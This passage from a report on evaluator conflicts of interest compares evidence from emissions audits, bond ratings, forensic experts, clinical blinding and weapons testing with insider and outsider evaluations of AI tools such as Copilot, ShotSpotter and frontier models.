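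The most useful comparison for AI evaluation is between cars tested under different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. The state let cars built before 2001 take the test with two indicators unready, but allowed newer cars only one, which made cheating easier on older cars. Competition from nearby rivals raised the pass rates of older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. The slightly stricter rule seems to have removed most of the opportunity to compete by being lenient, although it did not necessarily stop other kinds of cheating.

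Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates rather than measuring exhaust emissions, and they did not assign rivals at random. Their estimate also covers only the effect of extra competition, which is small compared with the whole problem. They cite earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently.

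New York also had fixed fees and official checks, as the new system in Gujarat did. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Yet garages that faced more competition were still more lenient. This suggests that taking away the customer's choice of evaluator helps in a way that fixed fees and occasional inspections don't. The comparison is loose, because Gujarat and New York differ in many other ways.

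The evidence from garages also casts doubt on whether using different staff helps. Most inspectors earned an hourly wage and gained nothing directly from passing a car. Yet Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Replacing the person who does the test may achieve little if the new person has the same employer and that employer needs the customer.

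### Bond ratings before and after the fee changed

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A company with a better rating can usually borrow at a lower interest rate. The agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

The four-year gap created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a general change in the economy or in the bonds cannot easily explain why S&P caught up.

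S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain by greater optimism at S&P alone.

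The study covers one switch by one agency. It shows that S&P became more generous but not which of its ratings were right, so S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned towards the interests of their investor clients, especially when the rated company's own investors were less sophisticated. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias instead of removing it.

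Jiang and colleagues cite later research on mortgage-backed securities that agrees with their results. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business, and the size of the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. This is rare evidence that separation inside one organisation can matter. It also shows the limit of separation, since the agency still sold the less accurate team's judgement.

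### Experts who believe they are on a side

The auditors in Gujarat probably knew that many of their readings were false. Analysts who test their own office's AI tool are more likely to believe their results, so experts who are trying to be objective may be a better comparison.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often advise courts on how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution or the defence usually hires them. The researchers offered experts free training in two standard methods of scoring offenders if they agreed to return a few weeks later and score real case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each of the 108 experts who returned met a lawyer for 15 minutes. The lawyer told half that he worked for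 the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All of the experts then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the consultation was staged.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a difference that large would mean a randomly chosen prosecution expert scored the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias.

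One of the two methods was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more is usually a warning sign. Prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The two sides' scores differed less on the other method, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement, so standardising the scoring seems to have reduced the bias but not removed it.

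The experts could not choose their side, and their pay did not depend on their scores. A short briefing and a sense of whom they were working for were enough to bias many of them. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When the researchers later sent the experts the results, the experts tended to think that someone else was at risk of bias. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

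There was no neutral group, so nobody can tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's experts too low, or both. The effect on real trials is also unknown, since a court considers much more than one score.

In real cases, experts can also choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence, but also more likely to refuse such cases altogether. Strong supporters were more willing to take them, whoever hired them. Similarly, people who are enthusiastic about AI might be more willing than sceptics to evaluate an office's AI tool. Letting an outsider choose the evaluator deals with this problem only if evaluators cannot easily decline.

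Later studies have had mixed results, and *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews several of them. Two studies of experts in Canada found similar differences in PCL-R scores. In another set of experiments, letters from the defence or prosecution swayed people playing expert witnesses, but a later team using such letters could not reproduce the effect. An experiment on child abuse cases found the bias mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

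Otzipka and Volbert's experiment had 159 participants in Germany who were trained to assess witnesses' credibility. Each read a summary of a child abuse case on behalf of the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. The three groups rated the witness about equally credible, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis in their reasoning on evidence against the witness than those working for the accessory prosecution.

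This result gives fair reason to doubt that every briefing biases every expert. It is weaker evidence against the American experiment than it may seem, because more than half of the participants were students, they worked online for a voucher of five or seven euros, and no lawyer met them in person. The researchers also fell short of their planned 206 participants because they could not find enough people with the right knowledge.

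Half of the participants used a formal method from intelligence work, in which analysts list rival explanations in a table and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or choice of evidence. Simpler instructions to consider both sides had also failed in the earlier experiments. This work offers little support for the hope that a training course or checklist will remove evaluators' bias.

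### Assessors who do not know which patient got the treatment

A more practical remedy, used in medical research, is to keep the evaluator from knowing which answer would be convenient. In a clinical trial, an assessor judges how well each patient did. The assessor is blinded if they don't know whether the patient received the new treatment.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. This is a strong design because both assessors see the same treatment and the same kind of patients, so a consistent difference between them probably comes from what the unblinded one knows. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) gives results for yes-or-no outcomes that need judgement. The odds ratios (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the odds without it) were on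 average 0.64 times as large when the assessor was unblinded, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

As an invented example, suppose half of the untreated patients do badly, and blinded assessors find that 45% of the treated patients do. An unblinded assessor with the average bias would find that about 34% of the treated patients do badly, so the treatment's apparent benefit would grow from 5 percentage points to about 16.

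Unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations when they scored patients on a scale. Each of these figures comes from a single meta-analysis, and the true averages could be much smaller or larger. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* cites a finding by Hróbjartsson and colleagues that unblinded assessors tended to overrate the treated patients but did not underrate the others. Analysts who want an AI tool to pass might similarly mark its doubtful answers generously while marking the clerks' work fairly.

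Other studies have compared trials that blinded their assessors with different trials that did not, and found an average difference close to zero when they combined objective and subjective outcomes. Including many outcomes that are hard to misjudge, such as death, would hide a bias in the rest. Trials that blind their assessors may also differ from other trials in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) therefore gives more weight to comparisons within the same trial, and concludes with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits on yes-or-no outcomes.

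*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found that, across 858 trials, blinding the assessors made no difference to the estimated harms of drugs, even for subjective outcomes. It again compared different trials, but in groups matched on other characteristics, so other differences between the trials are less likely to explain the result. Perhaps assessors who hope that a treatment works are generous about its benefits without hiding its side effects. If this carried over to AI, blinding would matter more for judging whether a tool's answers are useful than for counting its harmful errors, but this would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

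Patients' own reports are a bigger problem. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites an average exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations when patients knew which treatment they had received. Staff who pilot a new AI tool are in a similar position if their managers ask them afterwards how much it helped.

Blinding is cheap compared with hiring outsiders, and an organisation can do it with its own staff. At the records office, someone could mix the tool's decisions with the clerks', remove the labels and ask reviewers to judge them all. The reviewers might still want the tool to pass, but they wouldn't know which decisions to favour. Blinding would be harder with a tool that drafts letters, because reviewers might recognise its style.

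### Advisers who admit to a conflict

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on such conflicts includes it. It takes little money or effort, and neither side has to give up any power.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In the experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and some of these had to disclose this. Those who disclosed it exaggerated more, and people did not discount the biased advice enough even when they knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure. They may be making up for the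 discount they expect, and they may feel that the warning gives them moral permission to be biased. The researchers tested both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

In theory, disclosure should have no effect, but the experiment suggests that with real people it can make matters worse. A board that reads "the office that tested this tool also uses it" learns which way the score may be biased but not by how much, so it has no good way to decide whether a reported 95% should count as 94% or 85%.

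Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, however. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some found benefits and that feedback, sanctions or professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Although Cain is defending his own earlier finding, the point is reasonable, because it is easier to discount a known liar than a colleague who sincerely believes in a tool.

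Advisers in real markets also have reputations to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) used coin jars again, but their advisers could lose clients. They too found that disclosure could make the problem worse, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Competition had the opposite effect in the New York garages, where it made the evaluators less honest, because the clients wanted something different. Someone guessing the value of a jar wants the truth and will leave an adviser who misleads them, while a driver wants a pass and will leave a garage that finds the fault. Competition among AI evaluators should therefore reward accuracy if the approving authority picks the evaluator, and leniency if the mission owner does.

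### From a chimney to a model

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, a ministry would assign evaluators to its offices, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests without warning. Some proposals for paying AI evaluators include only the common fund, which might do little if the mission owner could still pick a lenient evaluator.

Repeating a measurement is harder with an AI tool than with a chimney. In Gujarat, the second team could sample the same outlet for the same pollutants, with the same equipment, and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team testing an AI tool can rerun the first team's test on the same documents, which would expose invented results. But if it writes its own test, the wording of the prompts, the choice of documents or the model that marks the answers can change the score by tens of percentage points without anyone being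 biased. A bonus for agreeing with the second team, like the one in Gujarat, could then reward evaluators for guessing that team's preferences.

AI evaluations would also provide fewer measurements. The Gujarat auditors filed more than 13,000 readings over the two years, enough for honest errors to average out and consistent bias to show. If two honest teams each test a tool on 100 new documents, with chance errors of 3 percentage points, their scores will typically differ by about 4 points. A single repeat test therefore cannot expose an evaluator who inflates scores by 3 points. Twenty repeat tests could, because the chance error in the average difference would fall to about 1 point, but an AI evaluator may not do 20 comparable evaluations in a year.

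The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories the chance to switch on their filters. An AI vendor that knows when a test is coming can likewise adjust the tool for it, and can also change the model afterwards. A useful repeat test would have to be unannounced and examine the version in service, using documents the vendor has not seen.

The size of the Gujarat effect is a poor predictor of how much the same reform would improve AI evaluations. Many of the auditors there had probably not done the work, so there was a lot of false reporting to remove. An office whose analysts actually run their tests has less to gain. The modest, inconsistent effects in the forensic and medical studies are probably a better guide to bias in how those analysts score results. But those studies gave every evaluator the same files or patients, so none could leave out difficult cases,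 as an AI evaluator often can. The studies may therefore understate the total bias.

Random assignment could also have greater drawbacks in AI than it had in Gujarat. An auditor can measure particulates without knowing much about textiles, but someone testing a hospital's or a records office's tool has to understand what a serious mistake looks like there. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Their experiment did not measure how much assigned evaluators miss because they lack inside knowledge. Measuring that requires insiders and outsiders to test the same tool.

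## Insider and outsider evaluations of the same tools

The experiments on auditors, experts and doctors changed an evaluator's stake and held most other things constant. When an interested party and an outsider assess a real tool, they usually also differ in which cases they examine, how they count success or how they set the tool up. Their results can therefore differ widely even if neither side is biased. In several of the best-documented pairs, the metric is the largest source of the gap, but the interested party helped choose that metric.

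### Three evaluations of one office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In late 2024 the British government gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service ran the trial as part of an initiative to drive AI adoption in the public sector, so it had an interest in a good result. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported as its main finding that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

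This figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, not from timing people's work. Users picked a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people answered, about 36% of those with licences, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Just 2% of them said they had never used it, while usage records suggest that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, which is an extreme assumption, the average would be about 9 minutes.

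The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, also had its own evaluation team study its 1,000 licences. This was also an adopter's evaluation, but the team asked harder questions. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

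Adjusting for the answers to these two questions reduces the average saving from a little over an hour per task to less than half an hour, when the department's figures are weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. The adjusted savings come to about 24 minutes per person per day when spread over five working days and the 300 people whose diaries the team analysed, close to the 26 minutes in the larger trial. Without the adjustments, the figure would have been nearly an hour per person per day.

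Staff in the two evaluations therefore believed they saved similar amounts of time, but the evaluations differ on whether this raised productivity. In the larger trial, 63% of users believed that their productivity would decline without Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the six colleagues without Copilot whom it interviewed had not noticed any improvement. This is weak evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the department interviewed so few of these colleagues and says that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected limited data on them.

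The department also watched a few staff do set tasks, with and without Copilot. A second analyst then marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these sessions with the diaries.

| Task | Saving in diaries | After adjustment | Timed with Copilot | Timed without | Accuracy with / without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 96 min | 48 min | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
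| Data analysis | 120 min | 36 min | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 min | 0 min | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 12 min | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |

Staff reported that Copilot saved them a lot of time on data analysis, but those who used it for this task in the sessions took longer and made more mistakes. Copilot users in the sessions did write summaries much faster and better, so the self-reports were not wrong for every task. Only 11 people took part in the sessions, so one unusually slow or skilled person could have changed the result for any task.

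A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a large comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 similar staff without licences, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, about a quarter less than the 26 minutes. The answers were still self-reported, and staff had received licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through managers or colleagues. The evaluation that found 26 minutes also covered different staff and asked different questions, so the seven-minute gap is weak evidence of whether an evaluator's stake in the tool affected the results.

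Government bodies carried out all three evaluations, but others presented the first as stronger than it was. A minister told members of Parliament that the trial used "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, Microsoft's advertisement for a talk on the results, described them as an "Independent Evaluation". The Government Digital Service is independent of Microsoft but not of the government's drive to adopt AI.

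### Gunshot alerts in New York

ShotSpotter uses outdoor sensors to detect gunfire. Software picks out possible gunshots, employees of the vendor SoundThinking review the recordings, and the police get an alert if the reviewers think they heard a shot. Two evaluations of the system reported very different results. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the vendor commissioned, put its accuracy at 97.69% across all customers from 2019 to 2021. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) found that between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months sampled led to a confirmed shooting.

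Most of this gap comes from the metric. The New York police and the vendor had agreed on a target of 90%, with this formula:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90%. SoundThinking is right that its contracts penalise poor performance, since it pays a penalty if it falls below the target too often, but only missed shootings lower the score.

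Edgeworth's measure counted a false alarm only if a customer had reported it to the vendor and the vendor had accepted it as an error. On that basis, 0.36% of alerts were false. Edgeworth checked whether customers who seldom report errors had distorted the result, and found that leaving out the least active tenth of customers changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. This check doesn't rule out distortion if even the more active customers report only a small share of errors. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) report that police in Chicago found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts. Edgeworth's measure would have counted any of those 45,620 alerts as correct if the police did not report it to the vendor.

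The Comptroller's low figure needs the same scrutiny. New York police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%), decided in 47 cases (5%) that there had been none, and could not tell in the other 771 (82%). So the share of alerts caused by real gunfire could have been between 13% and 95%. SoundThinking (2024) argued in a letter to the Comptroller that real gunfire can go unconfirmed because revolvers don't eject shell casings, people who fire guns leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and most gunfire never leads to an emergency call. The letter included recordings of what the company says are obvious gunshots that police had left unconfirmed.

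This is a good objection to treating unconfirmed alerts as false, but it applies equally to the vendor's figure, because an alert can be wrong without the police complaining about it. Even the 5% of alerts that New York police positively ruled out is about 14 times Edgeworth's rate of false alarms. One month in one city may be unusual, but the difference suggests that many known errors never reach the vendor's records.

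A dispute about response times was easier to resolve. Public data suggested that police reached the scene about five minutes sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after an emergency call, but those calls included reports of robberies, knife attacks and other emergencies. When the auditors compared alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors, the advantage fell to 1 minute 38 seconds. About two-thirds of the original advantage had therefore come from comparing different kinds of incident. The police replied that callers often hesitate before they ring, which would make the real advantage larger, but neither side has data on how long callers wait.

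The outsider also presented its findings in a way that favoured its own case. The audit had separated unconfirmed alerts from unfounded ones. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), New York City Comptroller Brad Lander merged the two and said the system sent officers out to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time", although his own auditors had shown this for only 5% of alerts.

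A proper test would measure both kinds of error directly, for example by firing guns and setting off firecrackers at recorded times and places. Matthews and colleagues argue that customers' error reports cannot replace rigorous testing. The auditors asked the police to evaluate the tool more thoroughly before renewing the contract, and the police answered that this was not feasible in the time left. Lander's office sent the renewal back in February 2025, but only over procedural faults such as an extra optional year, because it has no power to refuse a contract on its merits. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the Arizona city also renewed, and notes that there is limited data on whether the technology is effective.

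### Predicting violence and sepsis

Two older comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of having a stake in the result, because both sides used the same statistical measure. Prisons, courts and psychiatric hospitals use scoring systems to judge who is likely to become violent, and the designers of these systems often publish studies of how well they work. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) pooled 83 studies and compared those written by a system's designers or translators with those written by others.

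The diagnostic odds ratio was about twice as high in studies by an instrument's designers and translators as in other studies. This ratio is the odds that the instrument flags a person who later becomes violent, divided by the odds that it flags a person who doesn't. For example, an instrument that flags 30% of the people who never become violent would flag 72% of those who do if its odds ratio were 6, and 56% if it were 3.

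Designers may have got better results for legitimate reasons. They know the manual, can train the scorers, and may study groups similar to the one they built the instrument for. If so, their figures are accurate for expert use, but a prison that buys the instrument should still expect results closer to the independent figures. Designers may also have left disappointing studies unpublished, in which case their stake affected reporting rather than scoring. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two groups of authors did not assess the same people. But it covers many studies, so one unusual hospital or choice of metric can't account for the result. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

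The other comparison concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, sold a model that warned of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it, where guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

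Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. This is a fair objection to the figures on missed patients and alerts, which depend on the threshold. It doesn't explain the drop to 0.63, because moving the threshold does not change how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on local patients could change that figure, and so could a different definition of sepsis or of when it begins. The timing matters because a doctor's order for antibiotics is a strong clue that a patient has sepsis. A model will look better if the evaluator counts predictions made after the doctor has begun to act, although those predictions are of little use.

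Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the definition and the hospital rather than to bias, but nobody has shown how much. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients, so the 0.63 applies to a superseded version. Still, whatever the reason for the gap, the developer's figure was much too optimistic for this hospital, which shows why a buyer should test a model locally.

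Publication bias can also affect outside evaluations. A hospital has little to write about if it confirms a vendor's claims, but other doctors will read a paper showing that a widely used model missed two-thirds of the hospital's cases. Famous outside evaluations therefore probably overstate the typical gap between insider and outsider results.

### Developers' scores for AI models

AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, and outsiders can often run the same test within days. The two sets of scores are often less comparable than they should be, because the company and the outsiders tested different things.

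In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, tried the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Neither figure is a good guide to what AI can do now. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and more computing power, and Epoch had used an updated set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also showed a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's result. OpenAI had not made up its results, but it gave most prominence to a score that the publicly available model did not match.

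Meta's Llama 4 shows that an outside test offers little protection if the developer chooses what to submit. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so Meta did not control the marking. In April 2025 Meta advertised that a Llama 4 model had placed second, but the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower when the site tested it. The paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release, which also let it pick the best of many scores. The site's operators disputed how large an advantage private testing gives. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a rival developer, so they had a conflict of interest too.

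In both cases, the alternative explanation for the gap is that the two sides tested different products. That would clear the developers of rigging the measurements, but it wouldn't make their scores any more useful to a buyer. Outside standard-setters would have to set which version is tested and how much computing power it may use, as well as the questions and the pass mark.

Developers and outsiders also differ in which subjects they report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues, compared developers' release reports with evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only developers could say with authority where their training data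 came from or what a model had cost, and in interviews they said that such disclosures often got low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. Insider and outsider evaluations usually can't be compared on these subjects, because developers don't publish the information and outsiders don't have access to it.

Evaluators can also disagree when neither has an obvious stake. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a pilot by the US standards institute NIST in which volunteers and experts judged the risks of the same seven AI applications. On a ten-point scale, ordinary testers rated the risk that one application would give invalid answers at 5.00, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58. For another application, the experts gave the higher risk rating, 3.52 against 2.24 from testers who had tried to make it fail. A gap of one or two points between a developer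 and an outsider would therefore prove nothing by itself. But the disagreements in the pilot went in both directions, so if developers' scores are higher than outsiders' in nearly every pair of evaluations, ordinary disagreement can't be the whole explanation.

### Why so few pairs exist

Some licences forbid the buyer from evaluating the tool. Ho and colleagues describe a leading American law school that was about to become one of the first academic customers for a new AI platform. The licence barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, although its staff included experts on that subject. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suspect that it may have been standard wording in the vendor's contract. If so, customers with fewer lawyers have presumably agreed to it.

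Federal agencies in the United States have better protection. Under OMB's rules, they must ensure their contracts let them test tools used in high-stakes settings. But the rules are executive guidance rather than statute, so a later administration can withdraw them.

Outsiders who are allowed to test a tool may still lack the means to do so. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for one of the exercises, but there is no record of it running a model. Even governments that take part in an evaluation may be unable to repeat it. Researchers who test a company's models independently risk losing their access or receiving legal threats.

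Many organisations also never produce an evaluation of their own tools that could be compared with an outsider's. Ho and colleagues cite press reports about a leading law firm that spent more than a year trying out an AI assistant without rigorous measures of whether it made lawyers more productive. The New York police do not record whether detectives later confirm a shooting that officers could not confirm at the scene, so neither the police nor the auditors can say how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 were real.

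A legal duty to measure performance can help, but the tool's owner still chooses the metric. A 1993 law has required American agencies to set goals and report results, and critics cited by Ho and colleagues say agencies learned to pick targets they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration, for example, aims to cut the time it takes to process a disability claim to 215 days, partly through automation. Its performance plan includes almost nothing about how it will measure the accuracy of the automated tools. An outsider checking their accuracy would have no official figure for comparison.

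## Independent operational testing in the US military

When a US armed service wants to buy a major weapon, its own testers and the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) routinely evaluate the same tests separately. Most of these weapons are tanks, ships and aircraft rather than AI tools, but the people who want them have much the same conflict of interest as people who evaluate their own organisation's AI tools. DOT&E has operated for four decades, and in 2025 the government suddenly cut most of its staff.

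### How the arrangement works

Congress created the office in 1983. At the time, the officials who bought weapons also oversaw their operational testing, and this conflict of interest reportedly led to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly, according to *Test and Evaluation* (1997) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites two scandals of the period, the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, which examines how well weapons and their crews would survive enemy fire. It did so after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News'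 *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The mission owner is the programme office, which manages a weapon's development and has targets to meet for cost, schedule and performance. A major weapon usually goes through these steps:

1. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to see how the design is progressing.
2. The programme office and the testers draw up a master plan, which lists the tests, the money for them and the criteria. The test office has to approve it.
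3. Factories start making the weapon in small numbers. The service's own operational test agency writes a detailed test plan, and by law it can't begin until the test office approves the plan.
4. Ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat.
5. The service's test agency reports its conclusions. The test office analyses the results itself and tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the testing was adequate, whether the weapon is effective (typical users can do the job with it) and whether it is suitable (it is reliable, safe and maintainable enough for the field).
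6. A senior official decides whether to start full production.

Major programmes must complete operational testing before they can go beyond low-rate production, according to a Department of Defense budget document. The rule doesn't require them to pass.

The arrangement includes most of the eight separations, at least in part:

| Separation | In place? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Different staff | Yes | The service's testers do not work for the programme office, and the test office is separate from both |
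| Separate reporting line | Mostly | The test office reports to the Secretary and Congress, but the service's testers belong to the service that wants the weapon |
| Separate budget | Partly | The test office has its own budget, but programmes pay for most of the testing |
| Outside choice of evaluator | Yes | A programme office cannot shop around for other testers |
| Outside standard-setting | Partly | The services help to set a weapon's requirements, but the test office approves the test plans |
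| Guaranteed access to evidence | Mostly | The test office monitors operational tests and analyses the data itself |
| Right to publish | Mostly | The law requires an unclassified annual report, but the Pentagon has restricted what the public can see |
| Power to stop deployment | No | Officials can order full production despite a bad report |

### A tank that failed its test

The M1A2 was an upgrade of the Army's M1A1 tank. During its operational test in 1993, the turret and main gun moved without a command, the machine gun fired inadvertently, and hot surfaces burned people who touched them. The tank also used 15% more fuel, had too many battery failures and was less reliable than required. The test office concluded that it was unreliable and unsafe, and therefore unsuitable for the field, but the Army's own testers disagreed.

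The Pentagon approved full production anyway. The Army called a second test unnecessary, but the test office secured one through a letter from the Secretary of Defense, which went to Congress with the office's report. The Army then proposed to judge the tank's reliability by secondary measures, which GAO did not consider a credible basis for reversing the first result. The test office insisted on better data and a comparison with the M1A1. Several of the improvements were meant to help commanders coordinate their tanks. Testers could not measure this directly, so they compared how units moved when carrying out operations with each model.

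In the second test, in 1995, the turret again moved by itself and the tank lost power. The testers paused while the Army changed the design again. When they resumed in July 1996, the safety problems were gone, and the testers found the tank suitable.

The turret fault returned in 1995, after the Army had tried to fix it, which is strong evidence that the test office had been right about the first test. The office could not stop the purchase, but its report led to another test, which led to a safer tank. Because the office had no veto, however, the Army was presumably buying tanks with a known fault in the meantime.

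The M1A2 was one of 13 weapons that GAO studied for its 1997 review. The test office and the service disagreed about five of them, and the office was usually less favourable. The Air Force rated Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft, "suitable with deficiencies", while the office found it unsuitable as tested because it had demonstrated only 18 of 71 performance criteria. The Air Force testers had also wanted to write "nothing significant to report" for periods when hills kept the radar from detecting anything. The Pentagon approved full production of Joint STARS too. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), an earlier review of six weapons, also found that the office had some effect on testing but very little on major production decisions.

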